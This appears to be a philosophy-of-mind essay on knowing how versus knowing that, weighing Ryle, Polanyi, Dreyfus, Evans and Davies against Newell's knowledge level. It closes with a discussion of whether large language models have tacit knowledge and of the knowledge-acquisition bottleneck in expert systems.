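The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing *how* to do something is different from knowing *that* something is the case. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked the "intellectualist legend", the view that to do something intelligently is to consider some truths and then act on them. He pointed out that a poor chess player does not become a good one just by hearing more truths about chess.

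Ryle's best-known argument is a regress, which philosophers reconstruct in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that nobody can do anything intelligently without first considering a relevant truth.
2. Considering a truth is itself something that people do well or badly. For example, someone may pick a maxim that has nothing to do with the situation.
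3. So to consider the first truth intelligently, a person must consider a second, and before that a third. She never gets as far as acting.

In 1975 the philosopher Carl Ginet replied that the first step is false. Someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door uses her knowledge that this will open it, but she doesn't need to put the thought into words, even silently. On this view, Ryle showed only that people can act on what they know without thinking about it.

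Others have restated the regress argument in a form that Ginet's reply does not answer. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot when reversing is intelligently using what she knows, even if she does it without deliberating. If using a fact at the right moment takes know-how, and know-how is just knowledge of more facts, the regress starts again.

The original regress doesn't affect Newell, because in his account the agent never consults the knowledge that an observer ascribes to it. The revived version concerns what Newell called access, which he also assigned to the symbol level. But the knowledge level then treats everything an agent knows as always available, so it can't distinguish between two drivers who know the same facts about blind spots when one remembers to look and the other usually forgets. Ryle would say that the driver who remembers is more intelligent.

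Ryle and Newell are closer on another point than their vocabulary suggests. Ryle adapted a story by Lewis Carroll about a student who accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and adding more premises doesn't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to use it, not having an additional piece of information. Newell likewise thought that a list of statements is not knowledge unless some process can use it.

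Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, complains that recent philosophers have turned Ryle's phrases "knowing how" and "knowing that" into names for two kinds of mental state. Her puppy, Rasteau, has learned to sit on command. Saying that he knows how to sit when told means the same in this context as saying that he knows that he should sit. She sees no need to add that he has grasped a proposition. An observer using Newell's definition could agree, since both descriptions lead to the same predictions.

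### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view in *Knowing How* (2001). Part of their case comes from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question, such as that the kiosk at the station sells them. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should be true if there is some way of swimming that Mary knows to be a way for her to swim.

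In a simple counterexample, a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truthfully tells you, "That is a way in which you could swim too." You believe the instructor, so you now know a fact of the right kind, but you may still be unable to swim.

Stanley and Williamson answered that you must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". Roughly, you have to think of that way of swimming as something to do and not just as something you are looking at. Critics found this notion obscure, and John Koethe suspected that it reintroduced know-how under another name. Stanley later tried to do without this notion by arguing that you need to know how you can swim in your present physical state, not how you could swim after training.

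Ephraim Glick's example is a problem for that as well. Mary is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. Someone shows her a film of herself swimming the day before and tells her that this is how she can swim now. She correctly believes this, but she would still sink if she tried to swim.

Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the practical mode less mysterious by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can carry out. Similarly, someone who represents swimming practically represents it as steps she can perform.

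The comparison helps, but for Newell a program belongs to the symbol level. If Mary before and after her memory loss differs only in her program, she has the same knowledge in two encodings, and an observer can't predict from a knowledge-level description when she will sink. Newell could avoid this by denying that she has the same knowledge. Under his definition, an observer can refuse to ascribe knowledge of how to swim to anyone who wants to stay afloat and is strong enough to, but sinks. But then the swimmer must know more than the fact in the instructor's sentence, because the person who sinks knows that fact too.

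The grammatical argument matters less here, because Newell was proposing a technical definition for a science, and that definition doesn't depend on which verb a language uses. Critics have pointed out that Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something, which never takes a "that" clause or a question. Defenders reply that if the Russian sentence correctly translates the English one, the two are true in the same circumstances.

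### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, considered skill from the performer's point of view. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and his first examples were cycling and swimming. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or the wrong idea, and still ride without trouble.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A batsman has *focal* awareness of the ball, which he attends to, and *subsidiary* awareness of the feel of the bat, which he relies on without attending to it. If he looks at the bat, he misses the ball. A performer knows the parts of a skill mostly by relying on them, so he can't say what they are.

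Polanyi's claim is more limited than it may sound, because he accepted that a study of someone's movements can identify some of the parts of a skill afterwards. But people can ride a bicycle without any such study, and learning the parts one by one doesn't teach them how to combine them. He answered the objection that teachers do pass on skills by saying that the pupil has to discover something the teacher's words leave out.

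He also cited experiments by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People came to anticipate the shock when they saw the right syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when asked. In related work, some participants noticed what brought on the shocks and avoided them deliberately. They behaved differently from those who avoided the shocks without knowing how. If being able to identify the danger changes what people do, then the two groups differ in what they know by Newell's definition.

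In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gave a rule that cyclists follow without being aware of it. A cyclist who leans to one side will fall unless she turns towards that side. In a steady turn, gravity tends to tip her inwards, while her tendency to carry straight on tips her outwards. The two effects balance when

tan θ = v²/(gr)

where θ is the angle of lean, v is her speed, r is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Rearranged, this gives

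r = v²/(g tan θ)

Her weight has cancelled out, so the rule is the same for a child and an adult. For a lean of 5 degrees it gives:

| Speed | Radius of the turn |
|---|---|
| 5 metres per second | About 29 metres |
| 2.5 metres per second | About 7 metres |

At half the speed, she needs a curve with a quarter of the radius.

Suppose that a neighbour watches her ride. He ascribes to her the goal of staying upright and knowledge of this rule, and predicts that for the same lean she will turn much more tightly when she is going slowly. He will be roughly right. (Only roughly, because real riding is a series of small corrections and not one steady turn.)

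He then offers her ten pounds to tell him the radius of her turn at 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees. She wants the money, she is able to say "29 metres", and the answer follows from the rule. So the principle of rationality predicts that she will say it, but hardly any cyclist could give that answer. Many would also give the wrong reason for staying up. They think the spinning wheels keep the bicycle upright by acting as gyroscopes, but a bicycle is still easy to ride when an extra wheel spinning the other way cancels that effect.

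Lack of time may explain why people are slow to factor 2021, but it doesn't explain this failure. A cyclist who has never studied physics won't arrive at 29 metres by thinking about how she rides. She could ride in a circle and measure it, but then she would be learning the answer from observation. By Dietterich's test, which gives the agent unlimited time to think, she doesn't know the rule, although she steers as if she did. Conversely, a physicist who has never ridden a bicycle can state the rule but still falls off, even though he wants to stay upright.

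The neighbour could ascribe less knowledge to her, crediting her only with some entries about riding from Newell's imaginary table: at this speed, leaning this far, turn the handlebars this much. If "this much" is a feeling and not a number, nothing about metres follows from these entries. This is the practical mode of presentation again in a different form, and here it is useful because it allows the neighbour to predict her steering without predicting her answer.

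He could instead treat whatever controls her steering as a small, separate agent that has knowledge of balance but cannot speak. Newell allowed observers to describe components of a system this way. But the knowledge would then belong to part of her, whereas an ideal agent in Newell's sense has one body of knowledge that serves all its goals.

### The sugar factory

The cyclist may lack only the vocabulary of physics. *On the relationship between task performance and associated verbalizable knowledge* (1984), by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, reports three experiments with tasks that rule out this explanation, because the questions people were asked concerned the same numbers they saw and chose during the task.

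In one task, participants managed a simulated sugar factory. On each trial they chose one of twelve sizes of workforce, from 100 to 1,200, and the computer displayed the resulting output, between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. Their job was to reach an output of 9,000 tons and keep it there. They didn't know that the computer was using this formula:

output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1

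Here output is in thousands of tons and workforce is in hundreds.

The minus sign makes the factory awkward to control. Without the random part, a factory that has just produced 6,000 tons will produce 12,000 on the next trial if it has 900 workers. If the workforce stays at 900, output then falls back to 6,000 and rises to 12,000 again. But if output is already at 9,000 tons, 900 workers will hold it there.

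An output within 1,000 tons of the target counted as a success. A player who chose at random would succeed on roughly one trial in eight. Even someone who used the formula perfectly would succeed on only about five trials in six, because the output was partly random.

Practice, in sets of 30 trials, made people significantly better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it would respond. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. People who controlled the factory well tended to give worse answers than those who controlled it badly.

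This looks like the case of the cyclist and the physicist. If practice had added to a single body of knowledge that served every goal, it should also have improved the answers.

David Shanks and Mark St. John disputed that reading. In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (1994), they reviewed many experiments that seemed to show unconscious learning and found the evidence unsatisfactory. They argued that such an experiment must test participants for the information that actually improved their performance, and that the test must be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that participants consciously know.

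The sugar factory may not meet the first condition, because players might never learn anything like the formula. They might only remember particular successes, for example that 800 workers brought output from 7,000 tons to about 9,000. Someone with enough of these memories could run the factory well and report the memories if asked, but still fail questions about situations she had never met.

Axel Buchner, Joachim Funke and Berry herself later offered an explanation of this kind for the strangest result. Good players keep the factory near its target and so see few different situations, while bad players let it swing between extremes and so learn more about how it responds in general.

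Other work suggests that people could explain some of what they had learned, but only after a delay. William Stanley and colleagues (1989) had players explain at intervals how to do the task. Newcomers who received these explanations did better than those who received none, although the players' own scores tended to rise before their explanations became useful.

If Shanks and St. John are right, this case doesn't count against Newell's account, because the players had ordinary knowledge of a collection of cases and the observer mistakenly ascribed a general rule to them. He could discover the mistake from their behavior alone, by setting a new target that would take them into unfamiliar situations. A player who knew the rule would adjust quickly. But the criticism helps Newell less with the cyclist, who handles a continuous range of speeds and angles and can't report her successes one by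 one in a form that would teach anyone to ride.

### Could anyone state what an expert knows?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley and a long-standing critic of AI, thought that finding the right questions would not solve the problem. With his brother Stuart, he described five stages in learning a skill, from the novice, who follows stated rules, to the expert, who no longer uses rules but sees what the situation calls for and responds to it.

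*Mind over Machine* (1986), by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, describes a test of the chess master Julio Kaplan. He had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own. The brothers took this to show that his play didn't depend on conscious analysis, but he could still have been applying rules unconsciously.

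According to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, Dreyfus held that nobody can describe the higher levels of skill and put the description into a machine that would imitate them. He also thought that machines that learn from feedback could never become experts, because expertise depends deeply on having a body.

That second claim was wrong about chess. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program with no body, learned the game from only the rules by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. Yet the way it learned partly supports the first claim, since nobody wrote down the skill it acquired. Newell's definition still applies to AlphaZero, because an observer can ascribe knowledge of chess to it based on its moves. Dreyfus's first claim is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to build a program by interviewing an expert than it is for Newell's definition.

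More fundamentally, a skill may have no content that a sentence could express. Kirsh (1991) examined, in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, the assumption that English or logic can describe what a system knows at each step of its thinking. Kirsh noted that a designer may have compiled the knowledge into procedures, so the system only acts as if it were drawing inferences.

The designer risks mistaking his own concepts for the machine's. Kirsh's example is a robot arm that draws circles with a pair of compasses. We would describe a circle as the set of points at an equal distance from a centre. If the paper is crumpled, however, the robot's procedure no longer produces a curve whose points are equally far from the centre along the surface. A robot that had the concept of equal distance and could sense the shape of the paper ought to adjust, so success on flat paper doesn't show whether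 the robot has the concept.

A similar test for the cyclist is a bicycle with reversed steering, whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebars right. If she were applying a general rule about speed and radius, she would turn the handlebars the other way once someone explained the change. People who try such bicycles usually fall off at once. Their know-how seems to apply only to ordinary handlebars, so the neighbour was wrong to ascribe the general rule to her.

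Kirsh also objected more generally that, for some systems, an accurate description in English would be so long and peculiar that nobody could use it. In a neural network, the designers decide what the inputs and outputs stand for, but most of the states in between needn't correspond to any sentence. Neil Levy and Ellen Fridland have raised a related difficulty about human movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy argues that the representations behind skilled movement are not made of concepts, so a theory that explains skill only by propositions and practical concepts leaves them out.

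Newell's description of an agent leaves out its intermediate states, so he doesn't need sentences for them. An observer doesn't always need sentences either, because he can simulate the agent. Someone who rides a bicycle can predict where another cyclist will slow down for a corner by imagining taking it himself, even if he can't state a rule. This appeal to the observer's own know-how is probably Newell's best defence, but it helps only observers who have the skill, and it doesn't give a scientist a description to publish or a programmer anything to build.

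Some of what looks like know-how may not be in the agent's mind. Kirsh describes a robot whose hand yields to whatever it touches. To pick up an object, the robot only needs to move its palm to the object's rough centre and close its fingers. It doesn't have to work out the object's shape, the final position of every joint in its hand, and a path for each joint, as engineers once thought a robot must. An account that credited this robot with knowledge of the shape would be false.

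A bicycle similarly helps its rider balance. A riderless bicycle pushed off at the right speed can stay upright for a while by steering into its own lean. Newell would have assigned such contributions to the agent's body or its surroundings. The observer still has to find out how much these contribute before deciding what knowledge to ascribe to the rider.

Clancey drew a stronger conclusion from Ryle, that a capacity to perform cannot be reduced to knowledge-level descriptions of it. This is true in the sense that a description of swimming does not give anyone the ability to swim. But Newell could accept this point, because he distinguished what an agent knows from what an observer writes down about it.

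### Basden's tacit level

Another kind of knowledge that people seldom state comes from living among others. If a dinner guest asks "Can you pass the salt?", a host who says yes and does nothing has understood the words but missed the request. Linguists call the study of such things pragmatics and treat it separately from the study of sentences' literal meaning.

Basden proposed a sixth computer level, the tacit level, directly above the knowledge level. It would cover cultural connotations, values, shared background and assumptions about context. People are usually less aware of these than of what their words mean. He left open whether the tacit level is separate or just part of the knowledge level.

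The case for a new level seems weak. An observer can ascribe to the host a goal of being polite and the knowledge that people who ask this question want the salt. The principle of rationality then predicts that the host will pass it. Linguists may have good reasons to separate pragmatics from literal meaning, but Newell never limited knowledge to literal meaning. The extra level also wouldn't help with the cyclist, because how she balances, which she can't put into words, isn't a social convention.

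In the companion paper, Basden makes a distinction that is more useful for her case, between the knowledge that an agent's symbols directly represent, the knowledge the agent is using in the present situation, and everything that follows from the represented knowledge. Newell's definition leads to the third, but an observer who wants to predict behaviour needs the second. It is difficult to find out what knowledge an agent is using without studying the processes that Newell wanted to leave out.

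### Which know-how does the hypothesis cover?

Some philosophers think that a pianist who loses her arms in an accident still knows how to play. Newell can agree, because he separates an agent's knowledge from the actions it can take. The pianist can no longer perform the actions needed to play, but her knowledge might still show in other ways, for instance when she corrects a pupil's fingering.

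In the other case, Katherine Hawley's, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but when Susie smokes, she taps on her cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping infuriates him. She succeeds whenever she tries, yet few people would say that she knows how to annoy him. An observer who saw only her successes might ascribe the wrong knowledge to her. He could correct the mistake by taking away her cigarettes and leaving her the packet, since she would tap it if she knew that tapping annoyed Joe.

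Know-how counts as knowledge in Newell's sense to the extent that the agent's choices change suitably when its goals or circumstances change. Ryle's clown passes this test, since he tumbles on purpose to get a laugh and can stay on his feet when he wants to. The cyclist passes it too. Without having to state anything, she brakes before a sharp bend because she can tell that she wouldn't get round it at her present speed, and she takes a wider line if the road allows.

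Polanyi mentions a harder case, in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. If the experimenters had paid them to keep the noise going and the twitching had stopped, there would be some reason to say that they knew what the twitch did. If the twitching had continued, "habit" would be a better word.

The hypothesis can't account for the fine timing of a skilled movement. It also can't explain why a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball, since paying attention to something shouldn't reduce what he knows. Newell could leave both problems to the symbol level. Know-how that a person can use for one kind of action but not another is harder for him to explain. A cyclist, for example, can use what she knows to ride but not to answer questions about how she does it, however long she has to think.

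## Can two agents with the same knowledge follow different tacit rules?

Few people can say how they ride a bicycle or form a question. An English speaker turns "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who is tall happy?" and never into "Is the man who tall is happy?" The rule is to move the "is" of the main clause, not the first "is" in the sentence, but most speakers have never heard of it. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers unconsciously know a whole grammar of such rules. In this second sense, tacit knowledge is knowledge that a theorist can write down and that speakers use without being aware of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, all sides agree that if speakers know such a grammar, they know it in an importantly different way from ordinary facts.

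Newell thought his notion of knowledge was close to Chomsky's. He called knowledge "competence-like", and in a footnote he quoted Chomsky's admission that he used "competence", an invented term, to avoid having to explain "knowledge of language". But Chomsky also wanted to find out *which* grammar a speaker has. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules can fit everything a speaker says. If the speaker can't state any of them, it is unclear how anyone could tell which set she follows.

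### A language with a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans made the problem precise in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) by inventing a tiny language. It has ten names (*a*, *b* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G* and so on). Every sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. *Fa* means that John is bald, *Fb* means that Harry is bald, and *Ga* means that John is happy.

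Suppose Ann has learned all 100 sentences separately, like phrases from a phrase book. Ben has learned what each name stands for, what each predicate means and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, so you can tell either of them that Harry is happy by saying *Gb*. An observer who considers only what they know and want has no reason to describe them differently.

Philosophers who took up the example compare three theories of the language. All three give the same meanings for the same 100 sentences.

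| Theory | What it contains | What someone loses with one item |
|---|---|---|
| List | 100 statements, one for each sentence | One sentence |
| Words and a rule | Ten statements about names, ten about predicates, and one rule for combining them | Ten sentences, or all 100 if the item is the rule |
| Words only | Ten statements about names, and ten about predicates that also cover how to combine them | Ten sentences |

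In the third theory, the statement about *F* is that *F* followed by any name is true if whatever the name stands for is bald. The theory therefore needs no separate rule for combining words.

Evans thought that evidence could decide between the first two theories. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes Evans's two kinds of evidence. The first is how people acquire the language. Ben could learn the meanings of ten well-chosen sentences that together use every word once, and then understand the other 90 without having heard them. Ann would need lessons in all 100. The second is how people lose the language. If a head injury destroys Ben's grasp of *a*, he loses all ten sentences that contain it. If it also destroys his grasp of *F*, he loses 19 in all, since *Fa* contains both words. Ann could lose any sentence and keep the rest.

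Evans therefore defined tacit knowledge by the states that produce understanding. Ben tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if he is in a state with the following effect, for any predicate φ and any property ψ:

(Ben tacitly knows that φ means ψ, and hears φ*a*) ⇒ Ben judges that φ*a* is true if and only if John is ψ

If this only described behaviour, it would not clearly favour Ben's theory over Ann's list, since Ann and Ben both judge whole sentences correctly. Evans also required that a single underlying state help to explain Ben's reactions to all ten sentences containing *a*. Ben needs 20 such states, two of which are involved in any one sentence, whereas Ann needs 100, one for each sentence.

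Wright noticed that Ben's theory has 21 statements, not 20. The extra one is the rule for combining words, which has no state of its own in Evans's account, although the theory would be useless without it. Wright also objected that Evans's definitions are circular, because they define tacit knowledge of a name using tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. He granted that this circularity reflects how people ordinarily think about understanding a word, but he expected a better account of what a state of tacit knowledge does and when.

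### Davies's definition

Martin Davies, another philosopher, turned Evans's idea into a general definition. Someone tacitly knows a theory if the causal structure of their understanding matches the structure of the theory. If one statement in the theory is used to work out the meanings of several sentences, a single component in the speaker, which Davies called a causal common factor, must help produce the understanding of all of them. In the title of his 1987 paper, Davies asks whether a 5 per cent difference can matter, meaning the difference between 21 statements and 20.

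The pattern of loss is not enough to show which rules a speaker tacitly follows. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on the dispute, retells Davies's counterexample. A speaker has memorised the list, like Ann, but her brain stores it in a ten-by-ten square of memory cells fed by two kinds of nutrient, one flowing along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to the row of sentences containing *a* fails, she forgets them all, just as Ben would. But she still has only a list, and her loss resembles Ben's only because of how the nutrients happen to reach the cells.

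Davies answered by considering how speakers *revise* what they know. Suppose that Ann and Ben both learn from one sentence that *F* really means "bearded". Ben makes one change and so reinterprets all ten sentences containing *F*, while Ann corrects only her entry for that sentence and leaves the other nine as they were. Revision can also distinguish the second theory from the third. If people began to use *Fa* to mean that John *used to be* bald, and changed every other sentence in the same way, a speaker with a separate rule for combining words could make one change, while a speaker without it would have to make ten.

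The essay's objection is that a cleverer story about nutrients might imitate this pattern too. Perhaps one could, but it would need a mechanism that responds to a correction in one cell by making the matching change in the nine others, and no change where the word doesn't occur. Whatever it is made of, that mechanism would function as a rule for *F*. The objection is stronger against Davies's claim that the mechanism carries *information* about meaning, because he gave no full account of what information is.

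Wright made a related point. A theorist who wants to describe causes could keep Ann's list and add that one brain state is involved in all ten sentences containing *a*, without mentioning what *a* stands for. He preferred to compare speakers to homing pigeons. Nobody supposes that a pigeon believes a theory of navigation, but a programmer could write a program that turns what a pigeon senses into a direction to fly, and biologists could then ask how the bird embodies that program. The bird need not have a separate state for each statement in the program. Wright admitted that someone would first have to explain what it is to "embody" information. Alexander Miller argued in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) that Wright's proposal presupposes Davies's requirement of matching structure and so can't replace it.

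### Between content and algorithm

Cara, a third speaker, knows the same words and the same rule as Ben but uses a different algorithm. When Ben hears *Fa*, he first works out who *a* is and then what *F* says about him, while Cara starts with *F*. Both rely on the information that *a* stands for John and that *F* means bald. Ann differs from both because she relies on neither piece of information.

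The psychologist David Marr had distinguished three levels of explanation: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs it. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a "level 1.5" between the first and the second, which specifies the information an algorithm draws on. Ann, Ben and Cara compute the same thing, but only Ben and Cara draw on the same information. Davies's definition also applies at level 1.5, because it requires common causes but doesn't prescribe the algorithm's steps.

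This distinction is useful to a linguist, who wants to know whether speakers have a rule for questions but may not care in what order the brain applies it. The distinction is harder to draw outside toy languages. If Cara stored meanings only for pairs of words that often occur together and worked out the rest from rules, she would draw on different information for different sentences, and no single short theory would describe her.

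### Rules that serve only one purpose

Evans called these states tacit knowledge but denied that they were knowledge in the ordinary sense. In Wright's version of his argument, a rat that has been sick after eating some food avoids that food. A person who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but she may also warn her family, take tiny daily doses to build up resistance, or take a larger dose to get out of an obligation. What she does depends on what else she believes and wants. The rat only avoids the food, so crediting it with a belief adds nothing to that description.

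Ben's state for the name *a* is like the rat's in this respect. It helps him understand sentences containing *a*, and Evans held that the information was "not even potentially at the service of any other project". What Ben concludes from *Fa*, that someone has told him John is bald, is an ordinary belief that he can use however he likes. (Nothing stops a speaker of such a simple language from also having an ordinary belief about who *a* is. The argument is clearer for English, where speakers rarely have beliefs about the rules.)

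Stephen Stich made the same point in 1978 about states he called subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Suppose you believe that Chomsky is seriously mistaken if a certain rule is part of English grammar. Suppose also that your brain does use that rule whenever you understand a sentence. You still won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though you probably would if you came to *believe* that the rule was part of English. The state that stores the rule isn't available to general inference, so it can't combine with your beliefs to produce new ones.

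*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and concludes that such a state "isn't any form of knowledge", because it has no connection with reasons, justification or the speaker's own concepts. Newell wouldn't have cared about justification, but the state's isolation is a problem for him too. As with the cyclist and the radius of her turn, he would have to predict that speakers who know the rule for questions will state it if a linguist pays them to, and most of them can't.

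Daniel Dennett described the opposite case in 1978. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nobody had given the program such an instruction, and none of its stored statements amounted to one. The habit came from how its processes worked together.

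For someone taking Dennett's intentional stance, the designer's description is true because it predicts the program's moves. Davies would ask what caused those moves. Suppose one program has a single component that rewards early queen moves, and another gives points for attacking many squares, which in the opening happens to favour the queen. Even if both opened every game the same way, only the first would have a component for the habit, and a programmer could remove the habit by deleting that component. In the second, reducing the points for attacking squares would also change how the program used its rooks and bishops.

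*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard view on which neural networks resemble the second program. On this view, a theory of competence describes an idealised part of what the network does, but the network doesn't do it *because* it embodies the theory, even tacitly. Davies also doubted that networks could have tacit knowledge in his sense.

### Do language models have tacit rules?

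Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that large language models can have it. A model doesn't look up "Paris is the capital of France" in a store of sentences, as an expert system might. On the other hand, saying only that its answers fit the facts would not distinguish a model that had memorised each answer separately. Davies's definition falls between the two, and Budding breaks it down into three conditions:

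- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs mean something. Sentences do.
- **Causal systematicity:** inputs with a common pattern in their meaning produce their outputs through a common cause. One component might be involved in every answer about where the Eiffel Tower is.
- **Syntactic structure:** those inputs share some physical property that leads them to that common cause.

Davies thought networks failed the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". Without a shared pattern, there may be no shared cause. Budding weakens the condition, requiring only that inputs with similar meanings have *similar* patterns. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

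Budding may be weakening Davies's condition more than necessary. The first layer of a language model usually assigns "coffee" the same vector in every sentence, and context changes it only in later layers. Davies's original condition might therefore hold at the input for sentences that share a word. The weaker condition matters for paraphrases that use different words, but vectors can be more or less close, so it needs separate evidence that close vectors lead to the same cause.

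The main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 looked for where a model stores a fact. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They then altered the weights of one module so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to rewordings of the question and mostly left unrelated facts alone. Davies's definition predicts this pattern. If the model had memorised each wording separately, changing one answer would have left the others as they were.

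Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over and sometimes altered unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units help store many facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits at the location the search had identified. This is a serious difficulty, because it means a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact. A fact may also be spread over several layers. Budding's case rests on one early model, GPT-J. Later models seem likely to be similar, but the edits to GPT-J can't establish that.

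The experiment also tests something simpler than Evans's example. It suggests that the model has one component for a fact, whereas Ann would have one for each sentence expressing it. Ben has components for single words, which he combines to understand sentences he has never heard. To find such components in a language model, researchers would have to change how it processes "Eiffel Tower" or "is in" and check the effect on every sentence containing that phrase.

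In another respect, the edited fact looks more like ordinary knowledge than Ben's rules do. After an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model generated text saying that people walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The altered fact combined with another fact about Berlin to produce a new conclusion, which Stich's isolated states can't do. The edited fact may satisfy Davies's definition of tacit knowledge without being tacit in the way Evans and Stich had in mind.

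In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by what a model can do. This is much closer to Newell's approach. Even so, behaviour alone sometimes reveals a difference in structure. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube, it chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. Someone with a single idea of how round things behave would have given the same answer to both questions.

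They also discuss a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on more than a million random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The model saw only lists of moves and learned to predict legal ones. The researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. A single internal representation of the board therefore affects the model's choices after many different sequences of moves. This is better evidence of a common cause than the Eiffel Tower edits, but Othello is far simpler than the world people talk about.

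### Can Newell leave the difference to the symbol level?

Newell's obvious reply is that Ann and Ben have the same knowledge in two encodings, just as a semantic network and a set of rules can both encode the fact that robins have wings. Evans and Stich make this reply more attractive. If Ben cannot use his rules for his other goals, they don't belong in a description that treats all of an agent's knowledge as available. Describing them only at the symbol level avoids the false prediction that speakers can tell linguists their grammar.

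The reply works well for injuries. A blow to the head gives Ben no information, and Newell accepted that damage at a lower level can cause behaviour that a higher level can't explain.

It works less well for learning. Suppose that a new name, *k*, enters the language. Ann and Ben both hear *Fk* and learn that it means Kate is bald. Then someone says *Gk*. Ben understands that Kate is happy, but Ann doesn't, because she has never heard the sentence. They understood the same 100 sentences beforehand and have since received the same information, yet they now act differently. By Hector Levesque's test, two knowledge bases are the same only if they would give the same answers after being told the same things, so Ann's and Ben's were never the same. An observer using Newell's definition would also have trouble, because the knowledge he ascribes to them has to fit what they do later.

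He could decide that Ben knew something all along that Ann didn't, namely that a word makes the same contribution to every sentence. But then he has brought Ben's tacit rules back into the knowledge level, and with them the prediction that Ben can use them for anything. Or he could say that they knew the same things and simply learn differently. That puts Ben with Ross Quinlan's program ID3, whose conclusions from new examples nobody could predict at the knowledge level. (Ann might notice that *Fk* resembles her other sentences and guess what *Gk* means. It would still be a guess, since it doesn't follow from the sentences she has learned.)

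Assigning every difference in encoding to the symbol level also loses detail, because it puts the difference between Ann and Ben in the same category as the one between Ben and Cara, which affects only the order in which they process words. Newell could accept Peacocke's intermediate level as a coarse way of describing symbol systems without calling it a separate system level. This would be a small concession, but he would have to accept that some facts about encoding predict what people will learn and forget without any account of the steps they go through.

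This problem is most serious for the comparison between Newell's knowledge level and Chomsky's competence. Chomsky's competence includes a particular grammar, and two grammars can allow the same sentences with the same meanings. If Newell assigns the choice between them to the symbol level, much of what linguists study as competence falls at the same level as limits on memory and time, which the idea of competence was supposed to exclude.

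## Can an expert's know-how be captured in an explicit model?

Linguists try to write down rules that speakers follow but can't state. The builders of expert systems tried to do something similar for doctors and engineers, but their rules also had to run on a computer and give good answers. The work was slow. In the early 1980s Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of Stanford's research on expert systems, compared it to mining jewels of knowledge out of experts' heads one at a time, and called it the critical bottleneck in AI.

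### Mining or modelling?

On Feigenbaum's account, the knowledge is already in the expert's head and the difficulty is getting it out. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, lists the usual reasons. Experts may be too busy or unwilling to help, or may be unable to put everything relevant they know into words.

Clancey, who thought that knowledge-level descriptions always depend on an observer, called the bottleneck "a wrong and misleading metaphor". In his view, experts seldom have a finished set of concepts and rules to extract. The expert and the engineer build a model together, often the first anyone has made of the subject. The model describes something in the world, such as an infection or an electronic circuit, and includes a procedure for reasoning about it. The expert reports how such things tend to behave and how people treat or repair them.

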